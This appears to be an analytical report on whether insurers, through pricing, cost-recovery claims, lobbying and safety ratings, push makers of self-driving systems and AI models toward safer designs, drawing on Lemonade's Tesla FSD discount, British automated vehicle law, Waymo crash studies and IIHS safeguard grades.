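The total saving is smaller than the headline discount. A hypothetical customer who pays a base rate of $40 a month plus 6 cents a mile, and who drives 1,000 miles in a month, would pay $100 without FSD. If FSD drives half of those miles, the bill falls by $15, or 15%. Tesla's own insurance arm offers a discount of up to 10% for using FSD, according to Electrek. The two figures may apply to different parts of the bill, so they don't establish that Tesla, the company that knows the software best, offers the smaller discount.

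Lemonade justifies the discount with Tesla's figures, which show 52% fewer crashes with FSD overall, 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer on other roads. A flat discount doesn't fit these figures very well. For a customer with four-fifths of their crash risk on highways, they would imply about 24% fewer crashes (0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 63%), yet that customer gets the same 50% off each FSD mile. Lemonade could make up the difference elsewhere in its prices, but the published terms don't show how.

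The comparison has deeper problems. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and may well prefer easy roads and good weather. A supervising driver also prevents some crashes that the software would cause alone, so the figures measure the software and the driver together. And the cost of claims doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the number of crashes, because it also depends on how expensive the remaining crashes are, as the earlier example showed.

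Lemonade may have better evidence than it has published. Its president, Shai Wininger, said that Tesla's cars supply signals every second, that Lemonade combines these with its own insurance data, and that the results showed driving with FSD to be about twice as safe for the average driver. ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software* reports that Wininger gave no specifics about Tesla's data and said neither company was paying the other. InsideEVs also found it unclear what Lemonade was relying on. An insurer has a financial reason to get such an estimate right, since it pays the claims if the estimate is wrong. But a growing insurer can also underprice a new product for a while to win customers, so the discount doesn't prove how large the safety benefit is.

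Lemonade's claims should eventually show whether FSD reduces losses enough to justify charging half price for FSD miles. For example, if Lemonade charged 10 cents for an ordinary mile and paid out 7.6 cents in claims, it would charge 5 cents for an FSD mile. Claims on FSD miles would then have to average 3.8 cents for Lemonade to pay out the same share of premiums. If FSD cut claims by only 14%, each FSD mile would cost about 6.5 cents in claims, and Lemonade would lose money on it even before expenses.

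The 7.6 cents comes from Lemonade's gross loss ratio for cars, meaning claims as a share of premiums. Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability* gives this ratio as 76% for the third quarter of 2025, before the offer began. A year later, the company's overall gross loss ratio was rising (Cueto, 2026, *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money*), and it had a quarterly net loss of $43.7 million (Hemenway, 2026, *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*). Neither result is evidence for or against FSD, because both combine cars with homes, renters and pets, and the net loss also includes heavy spending on marketing. A proper test would compare claims per mile with the software on and off, for similar drivers on similar roads.

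The most promising part of the arrangement is that Lemonade's models account for which software version a car is running, as Claims Journal (2026) reports. Conventional premiums respond to a car's design only after years of claims. If premiums changed with each software release, Tesla could learn much sooner whether an update had made its cars safer, and owners could have a reason to care. So far, Lemonade has publicly promised to lower prices as FSD improves, but not to raise them if an update makes the software worse. Such a promise would be awkward for Lemonade, which needs Tesla's data to offer the product at all.

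### Price or published rating

Published crash ratings probably influenced the design of ordinary cars more than insurance prices did. Duong and Scott estimated that an IIHS award raises demand for a model by about 11%, and carmakers redesigned dozens of models after a single new crash test. No comparable estimate exists for the effect of premiums. Buyers mostly ignored IIHS's bumper tests, which are the closest thing to a direct comparison because they measured repair costs instead of injuries.

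One practical reason for the difference is that a crash grade is the same for everyone, so a carmaker can advertise it. Two neighbours can get very different insurance quotes for the same car, and neither can easily tell how much of the price is due to its design. The grade also concerns injuries, which buyers care about, while the premium also reflects theft, hail and the price of headlights.

Researchers have studied how crash ratings affect car sales much more than how insurance premiums do. Small differences in premiums could have influenced millions of purchases without anyone noticing. A good study would look for models whose insurance costs changed sharply while their crash ratings stayed the same, and check whether sales changed as a result. If they did, insurers could influence carmakers through premiums, even if buyers never read crash test results.

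## Recovering claim costs from manufacturers and AI developers

Unlike insurance prices, recovery actions can put pressure on a carmaker even if buyers never notice them. A company that has to repay insurers for crashes that its defective product caused has a financial reason to fix the defect.

### From a claim to a safer design

Suppose a car's driving software sometimes misreads faded lane markings and steers into the next lane. When this causes a crash, the car's insurer pays the people the car hit, then demands reimbursement from the carmaker. The carmaker pays, either after a trial or in a settlement. If it expects many more such demands, and better software would cost less than paying them, it rewrites the software.

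This works only under certain conditions:

- The insurance policy covers the loss. An insurer that pays nothing has nothing to recover.
- The law makes the manufacturer liable, and the insurer can prove its case.
- The customer hasn't signed the claim away. Any limits the customer agreed to usually bind the insurer too.
- The insurer expects to recover more than it spends on the attempt.
- The manufacturer has the money and feels the loss. If its own liability insurer pays and doesn't raise the premium, it has little reason to change anything.
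- The engineers learn of the claims while they can still change the product, and the change costs less than the claims would.

### When a claim is worth pursuing

In a hypothetical case, an insurer has a $12,000 claim against a carmaker and a 50% chance of winning, so it would recover $6,000 on average. If it needed $20,000 of expert evidence to show that the software was defective, it would lose an average of $14,000 by suing, so it would not sue.

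If the same defect has caused 1,000 such claims, the insurer can use the same evidence for all of them, and its expected recovery is $6 million. The insurer still has to connect each crash to the defect. If that costs $2,000 a claim, the insurer comes out $3.98 million ahead on average ($6 million − $2 million − $20,000). With these numbers, six claims are enough to make the case worth bringing. It is still a gamble because all the claims depend on the same question, so the insurer will probably win most of them or hardly any.

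The odds also affect what the carmaker does. If it expects another 1,000 claims, worth $12 million in total, it can expect to pay about $6 million. It would gain from a $3 million fix but not from an $8 million one, even though the $8 million fix would also save more than it cost overall.

A single insurer may not have enough claims to notice the defect. With 1% of the market, it would receive about ten of the thousand claims, scattered among ordinary collisions. Insurers could pool their claims by comparing records and sharing the cost of the experts. They would then face the free-rider problem again, because an insurer that stayed out could wait for the others to prove the defect and use their evidence for its own claims.

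When two insured cars collide, their insurers often use arbitration, an inexpensive process both have agreed to in advance, to decide who was to blame. This can hide a software fault, because if the arbitrator splits the loss between the two insurers, a carmaker outside the agreement pays nothing. Arbitration would put pressure on carmakers only if they or their liability insurers joined the agreement.

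An insurer and a carmaker could also agree on a formula, such as the carmaker refunding 40% of every claim in which the car's log shows that the software was driving just before the crash. On 1,000 claims of $12,000, the carmaker would pay $4.8 million, which is less than the $6 million it could expect to lose in court and more than the $3.98 million the insurer could expect to keep after its costs. Each further crash would cost the carmaker $4,800, so it would still gain by preventing crashes. If it instead paid a lump sum to settle all past and future claims over the defect, further crashes would not increase what it owed that insurer.

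Expensive repairs may make more claims worth pursuing. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Staying in the Driver's Seat* puts the cost of a Tesla's front fascia, the panel that covers the bumper, at $2,500 to $4,000, compared with $300 for a 2017 Volkswagen. It suggests that automated vehicles could bring a boom in recovery work, though the law firm specialises in that work and so has an interest in predicting one. With a 50% chance of winning, a claim pursued on its own would still have to exceed $40,000 to justify spending $20,000 on expert evidence.

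### The British scheme

Britain's law on automated vehicles provides for the recovery of claim costs. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the resulting deaths, injuries and property damage. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The rule applies only to models on a government list, and only while nobody is controlling the vehicle or needs to monitor it, which rules out partial automation. It doesn't cover damage to the automated vehicle itself.

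The insurer can limit this duty only by excluding an insured person's own losses from the policy if that person caused the accident by making prohibited changes to the software, or by not installing an update they should have known was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay other victims, but can then reclaim the money from the person responsible, as far as the policy allows.

Section 5 of the Act lets the insurer claim against anyone else who was liable to the victim, once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed what the insurer owes. If the insurer recovers more than it had to pay, the surplus goes to the victim.

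Section 5 does not make carmakers liable for anything new. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* explains that insurers would have to rely on ordinary product liability principles and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to claim against a vehicle's producer. The insurer therefore has to prove a defect, which is the difficult part of the case.

British insurers had asked for a right like this. Just Auto reports that the Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, an industry body, wanted drivers to have one policy for both manual and automated driving, and insurers to have a new right to recover claim costs from carmakers and software companies. They thought a separate product liability policy for automated driving would be too complicated and could leave victims without enough cover. The association's James Dalton defended the right as a way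 to keep premiums down and did not claim it would improve the software.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this arrangement and adds safety regulation. Developers of automated driving systems will need authorisation and must keep meeting its requirements while their vehicles are in use. The standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. In *Automated Vehicles* (2025), Clyde & Co expects this standard to influence liability claims as well.

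The 2024 Act may also help insurers obtain evidence. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, recommended requiring whoever controls a vehicle's data to give insurers what they need to decide claims. According to Hogan Lovells, the Act doesn't impose that duty, but it lets the government make data sharing a condition of authorisation or of an operator's licence. The commissions also proposed keeping the data for 39 months, which covers the three years an injured person has to sue plus three months to retrieve it.

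That retention period could be too short for recovery actions. The insurer's right to claim against the carmaker begins only when the victim's claim is settled. If the victim sued 35 months after the crash and settled a year later, the data might be gone before the insurer could start its case, unless the insurer had obtained a copy while handling the victim's claim.

Most of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* takes effect only when ministers make regulations to start it, according to the Act's official note. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that the offence of vehicle tampering has covered self-driving software since 1 January 2026. Permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that by late July the government was still consulting on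 the safety principles and had not responded to evidence on authorisation and data. A ban on calling a car "self-driving" in marketing without official approval will begin on 7 January 2027.

Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) confirms that the 2018 Act is in force, but the Act has had little to apply to. The government's list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), was still empty in May 2026. That should change if the government's pilot scheme goes ahead, because vehicles in the scheme must be on the list, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving vehicles take to the road*.

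Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in September. But *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that every car has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the journey. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that no fully autonomous passenger service had launched in Europe. Insurers had therefore probably never used the British right of recovery against a carmaker, eight years after Parliament created it.

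### Proving a defect in the United States

In most US states, crash victims seek compensation from a negligent driver, or from the manufacturer if a malfunction caused the crash, according to Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). A victim may therefore have to bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer before any insurer has paid them. If the law requires a human to supervise the software, Clyde & Co expects claims against both the human and the manufacturer, involving more defendants and more insurance policies.

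Product liability cases are hard to win. An article from the Cato Institute says that in most states, proving a defect requires showing negligence. It proposes replacing this system with "enterprise liability", under which a carmaker would pay for losses from any crash arising from the use of its vehicles. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. Compensation would probably cover medical bills, lost income and property damage but not pain and suffering. The scheme would apply to all new cars, including those with human drivers.

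One argument for enterprise liability is that a negligence rule gives carmakers the right incentives only if judges and juries can tell which safety features are worth their cost. If courts defer to what the industry normally does, a carmaker can escape liability by being no worse than its rivals. Under enterprise liability, a carmaker would pay for every crash, so it would have to work out for itself which features were worthwhile. A $300 braking system that prevented $500 of crash losses would save it $200 per car, whatever its competitors did. The price of each car would also include the cost of crashes that no reasonable design could prevent, so models that crashed less would have a price advantage.

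Drivers also cause crashes, and a carmaker can't make its customers put down their phones. The article responds that carmakers would work with auto insurers, which can charge people according to how they drive. That might work, but it would require new agreements between the two industries. The article also accepts that most new cars would cost more, which could lead some people to keep older, less safe cars for longer. The argument is more convincing for fully driverless cars, because there is no driver whom the law needs to keep careful.

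Enterprise liability would remove the $20,000 obstacle in the earlier example, because nobody would need experts to prove a defect. It might also leave insurers with fewer claim costs to recover, since victims could seek compensation directly from the carmaker.

### Recoveries from carmakers so far

Three news and web searches found only one suit by an insurer against Tesla, and it didn't involve driving software. They found no case of an insurer recovering claim costs from a maker of driving software, and no design change that followed from such a recovery. Such recoveries may exist, because the searches did not cover court records, and confidential settlements might not appear in those records either.

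The suit concerned a 2016 Tesla Model S that was charging in a garage in Carmel, Indiana, in February 2020 when a fire broke out. State Farm's *Complaint* (2022) alleged negligence and strict product liability and sought $1,271,702.26, according to Insurance Journal (2022). State Farm later dropped the suit, according to the title of Top Class Actions' *State Farm drops lawsuit against Tesla over family's garage fire*. Insurers drop suits because they have settled or because their case is weak, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the claim was sound. Recovery can also be slow. State Farm sued almost exactly two years after the fire, when the car was about six years old. Driving software could go through many versions in that time.

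Victims have won far larger sums. Clyde & Co describes a Florida case in which a jury awarded $329 million over a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. The jury put most of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla, and $200 million of the award was punitive damages against the company. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (July 2026) reported that Tesla had settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash. That crash also led to a defect investigation, so any later software change could have more than one cause.

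An insurer would recover much less from a verdict like the one in Florida, because it can normally claim only what it paid, not punitive damages. The division of blame matters even more for small claims. If a carmaker owes 33% of a $12,000 loss and the insurer has a 50% chance of winning, the expected recovery is $1,980. Connecting each crash to the defect costs $2,000 in the example, so even 1,000 pooled claims wouldn't be worth bringing. Recovery is therefore likely to put more pressure on makers of fully automated systems than on makers of partial ones.

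Recovery specialists mostly describe this work as still to come. Safety National's *Navigating Autonomous and Electric Vehicle Subrogation*, an account of a 2026 conference session, predicts a lot of litigation over the decisions automated vehicles make. Claims Journal's *Subrogating Automated Driving Systems and Autonomous Vehicle Failures* expects fewer minor collisions but larger average claims, which would need experts and product liability lawyers from the start.

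### From the deployer's insurer to the model developer

The same steps could apply to AI. Suppose a hotel chain (the deployer) uses a booking agent built on another company's model. The agent wrongly cancels thousands of reservations, guests claim $2 million from the chain, and the chain's insurer pays. The insurer then seeks the money from the model's developer, which gives the developer a reason to fix whatever went wrong.

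Insurers could share the cost of proving a fault in an AI model, and this could work well because the same fault could cause similar losses at many deployers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. Claims may also be getting larger. The paper contrasts the invented refund policies of 2022 with wrongful death suits in 2025 and 2026.

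But insurers also fear that concentration, because one fault could produce claims from many customers at once. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude losses caused by upstream model providers' failures while those losses remain uninsurable. This may be sensible for an insurer worried about its own survival, but it would prevent recovery from the developer through insurers. The hotel chain would bear the loss and have to sue the developer alone, without an insurer that could see the same fault at other companies. Insurers could preserve some of the incentive by covering these losses up to a low limit, since they would then have claim costs to recover.

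Even with cover in place, the insurer would have to separate the model's faults from the deployer's, perhaps by rerunning the same prompts on the model without the deployer's software. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify this work.

The threat of recovery can also make companies more secretive. Trout and colleagues say there is evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to partner with model developers and use the developers' data to monitor deployers. That would help insurers price the risk, but an insurer that relied on a developer's data might hesitate to sue it. Lemonade is in a similar position because it relies on data from Tesla.

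### Contract terms that block recovery

Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability. Suppose the hotel chain pays the developer $200,000 a year, and their contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. The insurer takes over the chain's claim subject to that cap, so it can recover at most $200,000 of the $2 million it paid. With a 50% chance of recovering that amount, its expected recovery is $100,000, which would not justify a $150,000 investigation. The cap also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent failures, because it would owe at most $200,000 under the contract for a failure that costs the chain $2 million.

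An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims. If the developer has promised to cover copyright claims over the model's output, the deployer's insurer may be able to use that promise. But a deployer can also indemnify the developer. If the hotel chain has promised to cover all claims that arise from its use of the model, the insurer might win money from the developer, which could then demand it back from the chain.

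A waiver of subrogation gives up the insurer's right to recover the cost of a claim from a particular company. These waivers are common in building contracts and leases, where they prevent one fire from leading to lawsuits among everyone involved. Insurers often accept a waiver that the customer signed before the loss, but a customer that signs one afterwards risks losing its cover.

Insurers also generally can't sue to recover a loss from someone they insured against it. Otherwise, a customer could pay for protection and still bear the loss. This rule could block recovery if the hotel chain's policy names the developer as an additional insured. The rule might not apply if the developer has a separate policy with the same insurer, but the insurer would then gain little by suing, because it might have to pay the developer's bill itself.

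The British law on automated vehicles avoids part of this problem. Section 5 gives the insurer the claim the victim would have had, and a pedestrian hit by a car has no contract with its manufacturer that could cap that claim. A similar law for AI could let insurers avoid such a cap when a model harms someone outside the contract. It wouldn't help insurers recover the deployer's own losses, such as a deleted database, and they would still have to show that the developer was liable to the victim.

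Trout and colleagues discuss a different legal change, which would make one party exclusively liable to victims of AI catastrophes. They note that this party could generally still seek to recover its costs from others. If the deployer were the liable party, who finally paid could therefore depend on the deployer's contract with the developer.

Insurers could also read a deployer's contract with its model developer before any loss occurs, and charge a lower premium if the contract sets a higher cap on the developer's liability and doesn't waive the insurer's right to recover costs from the developer. This would give large deployers a reason to bargain for better terms, though small ones usually have to accept whatever the developer offers.

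## What insurers have changed in automated driving

Insurers have tried to influence automated driving for about a decade. In 2016 IIHS warned NHTSA that drivers would mistake partial automation for something more capable, as the IIHS researcher David Kidd recalled in *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do* (2024). Since then, insurers and the organisations they fund have measured crash rates, advised companies, lobbied legislatures and graded some of the systems on sale.

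Much of this work can make cars safer only indirectly. Measuring crashes may only show how safe a car already is. Advice helps if somebody follows it, and a law helps if it requires something companies weren't already doing. The strongest evidence of influence would be a product change that insurers caused, such as earlier warnings for distracted drivers. Insurers have produced many measurements, and their lobbying has had some results, but it is hard to find a product that changed because of them.

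### Measuring how often driverless cars crash

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Swiss Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, has compared Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers. A liability claim usually means someone blames the insured car, so these claims are a rough guide to the crashes a car caused, while a crash count also includes the times another driver ran into it.

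The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, and Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for private cars in the same zip codes. Over the distance studied, that is about three claims, where human drivers would have had about twelve. The absence of injury claims was weaker evidence than it sounds, because even at a true rate of 0.8 injury claims per million miles, Waymo would have had about a 5% chance of driving that far without one.

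*Initial Indications* also notes that Swiss Re had to estimate how far the human drivers had driven, and that the estimate may be inaccurate. But the human drivers would have to have driven more than four times as far as Swiss Re estimated for their rate of property damage claims to be as low as Waymo's.

The second study, published in December 2024, covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. The human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving, according to Waymo (2024). Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims per mile than that baseline. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars that have crash avoidance features, which is fairer to human drivers because a robotaxi is a new car too. Against those cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

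Waymo supplied its own claims data for this research, and its head of risk and insurance, Tilia Gode, co-wrote the second study. The research was therefore not an independent audit of Waymo, though the results may well be right, since Swiss Re has a reason to want accurate claim rates. The series seems to have stopped. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how to price this kind of insurance, still relies on the 25.3-million-mile study, although Waymo had reported 200 million driverless miles by February 2026.

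*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a newer IIHS study, used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four areas. The comparison was difficult because companies had to tell NHTSA, until 2025, about incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported.

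IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the researchers dealt with this. They removed hundreds of duplicate records, along with incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without any real crash. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each of the 736 remaining crashes. They assumed that a person would have done so if an air bag had gone off, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard.

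Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, which was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Human drivers would have had roughly 200 crashes over the same distance (64 / 0.32). The method relies on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to exclude, but they would have to have wrongly excluded about 136 Waymo crashes to erase the difference. IIHS counted crashes regardless of who caused them, which may partly explain why it found a smaller reduction than Swiss Re did.

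Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied a lot between cities. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and, in a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. An insurer that used Phoenix's record to set prices in a new city could therefore badly misprice the risk.

The researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company volunteers its driverless mileage. They counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi developers, but didn't have the mileage to calculate rates. If companies can choose whether outsiders measure them, the safest ones have the most reason to agree. IIHS avoids this problem in crash testing by buying the cars itself, but it can't buy a Waymo robotaxi from a dealer.

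The data on partial automation are worse. HLDI's claims records don't show whether the system was on when a car crashed, according to IIHS. NHTSA has required crash reports from manufacturers since 2021, but Kidd complained that many were incomplete, unverified or duplicated. Companies had withheld more than 80% of the written descriptions of crashes involving partial automation as confidential business information. In 2017, IIHS had asked NHTSA for a database of which vehicles have these systems so that researchers could link it to crash and claims records, the method IIHS had used to show that automatic emergency braking works.

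None of these studies is evidence that insurers made Waymo's cars safer. Waymo's engineers built the system, and the researchers counted what happened afterwards. Evidence of an insurer's influence would be, for example, an insurer noticing that many claims came from passengers opening doors into cyclists, Waymo adding a warning in response, and those claims then falling. A favourable study could make a company less willing to change, because the company could show the result to regulators. But it could also put pressure on rivals if cities started asking them for similar figures before letting them operate.

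### The 2020 dispute over preventable crashes

IIHS once expected much less from automation. In 2020 it analysed 5,000 US crashes and concluded that self-driving cars would probably prevent only about a third, namely those that happened because a driver failed to perceive a hazard or was incapacitated, for example by falling asleep. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group of companies developing the technology, replied that the cars could prevent about 72%, as Bellon reported in *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention*.

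IIHS and the companies agreed that a self-driving car could help when a driver never saw the pedestrian. They disagreed about crashes in which the driver saw the danger but braked too late or swerved the wrong way. The companies said they had programmed their cars to avoid those mistakes too. IIHS didn't assume that the cars would do so, which was reasonable when there was so little driving to check the claim against. The companies' group also called such estimates "fundamentally speculative", but its own estimate of 72% was just as speculative.

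Waymo's later record is much closer to the companies' figure. The comparison is loose, because the 2020 estimates covered all crashes on American roads and the 2026 study covers one company in a few cities. Still, IIHS appears to have underestimated what a well-designed system could do, and its own researchers published the evidence. It is not known whether the other companies' cars do as well.

### Advising companies

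Some insurers work with developers directly. *Insuring future automobility* (Kester, 2022) draws on 31 interviews with insurers and other experts in Britain and the Netherlands. Kester groups insurers' responses to automated vehicles into three activities: taking part in pilot projects (or declining to), lobbying, and learning. The interviews also revealed a commercial conflict over who gets the data that cars record. Kester concludes that insurers help shape the rules for automated vehicles, but changing the vehicles themselves isn't one of the three activities. Interviews can miss effects that the interviewees don't know about, so this is only weak evidence that insurers don't influence design.

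Insurers may have become more closely involved. In 2020 an executive at Mobileye, which makes driving technology, told Bellon that the car industry was compiling a long list of road situations every driverless car should handle, and that insurers were taking part. The executive didn't say what the insurers had contributed. If they had added situations from their claims files, and developers had then tested their software on those situations, insurers would have influenced the product without outsiders seeing it.

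Waymo recently formed a partnership with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that the partnership covers fleet insurance, product liability, claims handling, vehicle recovery and safety research. Allianz's technology centre will contribute crash analysis, and the two companies may publish joint research once there are data. Waymo plans to start commercial service in Munich at the end of 2027, so any effect on safety in Europe is at least a year away.

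Unlike the insurers that funded IIHS, Allianz has a customer that designs the driving software. Allianz could in principle charge more until Waymo fixed a particular weakness, or refuse to cover the fleet in a city where it thought the cars weren't ready. But Browning doesn't describe any requirement that Waymo act on Allianz's advice, and Allianz, which hopes to expand with Waymo across Europe, may not want to push very hard.

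### What British insurers got

British insurers have had more success with the law. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research wanted a single policy and a right of recovery. More recently, Thatcham has also asked for measurable safety standards and safety data that outsiders can verify.

| What insurers asked for | What the law or the draft rules provide |
|---|---|
| One policy for manual and automated driving | The car's insurer also pays victims when the car was driving itself |
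| A right to recover costs from carmakers and software companies | The right exists, but the insurer must still prove that the company was liable |
| Clear, measurable safety standards | The 2024 Act sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver; the safety principles are still in draft |
| Safety data that outsiders can verify | Ministers can make data sharing a condition of authorisation, but the Act itself doesn't require it |

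Insurers got, in full or in part, what they requested on who pays after a crash, but their requests on how safely the car must drive and how anyone would check are still unsettled. When the government published its draft safety principles in June 2026, Thatcham's Tom Leggett welcomed them but said there was still no universally agreed definition of a "careful and competent" driver, according to Insurance Times (2026). He added that safety performance depends heavily on where and how people measure it. In Waymo's American results, for example, the company looks twice as good in Phoenix as in San Francisco. The draft principles still needed another public consultation and then Parliament's approval.

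Insurers probably affected the details of the 2018 Act more than the decision to legislate. The government needed some way to compensate victims quickly, and extending compulsory motor insurance was an obvious choice, so the similarity between the insurers' requests and the Act doesn't prove that lobbying produced it.

### What American insurers asked Congress for

In the United States, IIHS has asked for safety regulation, while the insurers' trade associations have put much of their effort into protecting the states' authority over insurance. Harkey, the IIHS president, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that a regulatory gap was leaving many drivers uninformed about what their cars could do, and called for active oversight by NHTSA.

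The trade associations were responding to the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. In return, an early draft appeared to stop states from limiting the introduction of automated vehicles. NAMIC's *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), submitted to a Senate committee in February, called this language vague and broad. NAMIC feared that the language could override state rules on registration, licensing and even insurance, and wanted liability after a crash to remain a matter of state law.

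A second association, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, took a similar position at the same hearing. According to Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026), it also wanted vehicle owners to control the data their cars generate and to be able to share it. Insurers could then ask their customers for the data without needing the carmaker's permission.

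The most useful safety measure NAMIC supported was another bill, the AV Safety Data Act. It would require companies to tell NHTSA how many miles their automated vehicles drive on public roads, and to report unplanned stops and crashes that involve injuries. IIHS could then calculate crash rates for every company instead of only for Waymo. NAMIC also has a commercial interest in this data. Under the principles it adopted in 2019, insurers should have crash data for underwriting and setting prices.

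In February 2026, after this lobbying, NAMIC thanked the House committee for changing the SELF DRIVE Act to recognise the states' role in registration and insurance requirements. This is the best evidence that insurers have affected federal legislation on automated vehicles, but other groups had also objected to the bill. Its sponsor, Representative Bob Latta, had already said that it wasn't meant to interfere with state laws of this kind.

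A subcommittee approved the revised bill by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, but its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). There were disputes over the bill's limits on state power and whether it required enough data. By late November the full committee still hadn't voted on it, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless it passes first.

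Other bills haven't filled the gap. In May the House committee advanced a broader car safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it contained no major provisions on automated vehicles. A separate transport bill includes such provisions, but only for commercial vehicles such as trucks.

If the SELF DRIVE Act had passed, the change NAMIC welcomed would have settled which level of government makes certain rules, but it would not have made any car drive better. The national repository of crash data described in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would have been more useful for safety. Regulators may act first, as the Trump administration is developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes these requirements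 as a response to mishaps.

### Ratings for partial automation

In March 2024, IIHS published grades for the safeguards in partial automation, which are the features that keep drivers paying attention and stop them from misusing the system. These grades are the closest thing to a crash rating for automated driving, though they don't cover how well the car steers.

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes tests in which engineers covered the lens of the camera that watches the driver, hid the driver's face, looked down, and took their hands off the wheel. If a system allowed hands-free driving, they also held a foam block about the size of a phone. The system should refuse to switch on in these conditions, or give an alert if it is already on. For tests on public roads, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to watch the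 traffic.

| Category | What IIHS looks for | Systems graded good, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Notices when the driver isn't watching the road or ready to steer | 0 |
| Attention reminders | Gives two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then adds a third or starts slowing the car before 20 seconds | 4 |
| Emergency procedures | Starts slowing the car within 35 seconds, calls for help and can't be restarted on that drive | 1 |
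| Lane changes | The driver starts or confirms every one | 12 |
| Restarting after a stop | Doesn't restart by itself after more than two minutes, or if the driver is looking away | 7 |
| Shared steering | Stays on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane | 11 |
| Other safety features | Works only with seat belts fastened and with automatic braking and lane departure prevention on | 3 |

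Only one of the 14 systems, Lexus's Teammate, earned an acceptable grade overall. When its driver looked away with both hands on the foam block, it gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. One system from General Motors and one from Nissan were rated marginal, and the other 11 were rated poor, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Two Genesis systems and another Lexus system took no emergency action if the driver ignored repeated warnings.

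Harkey said that the fixes were readily available, because in each category at least one system had done well, and that some might need only a software update. He was right about alerts and restarts, but his claim is less convincing for driver monitoring, where the best grade was "acceptable". A software update can't add a driver-facing camera to the Mercedes-Benz system, which had none.

It is hard to find evidence that any carmaker changed its driver monitoring or alerts because of these grades. When IIHS published them, it said some manufacturers were already updating their systems. Those manufacturers could have been preparing for the ratings, since they knew the ratings were coming and IIHS had originally expected to release the first set in 2022. But they also had other reasons, such as Tesla's recall in December 2023. The two Tesla systems that IIHS graded ran software from before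 that recall, so Tesla was already legally required to change its cars when the grades came out.

IIHS doesn't seem to have run a second round of tests, which could have shown whether the systems improved. In January 2026 its ratings page still listed the same 14 systems, and IIHS announced no new ones in its news releases from May to October. Carmakers responded much faster to the small overlap crash test, even though a car's steel structure is harder to change than its software.

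One explanation is that buyers want different things from the two ratings. A stronger cabin protects the buyer without requiring any effort. A driver who buys partial automation to make long trips easier may find an alert after four seconds a nuisance, much as drivers in the 1970s found the seat belt interlock. If so, a carmaker that changes its system to earn a better grade could lose sales.

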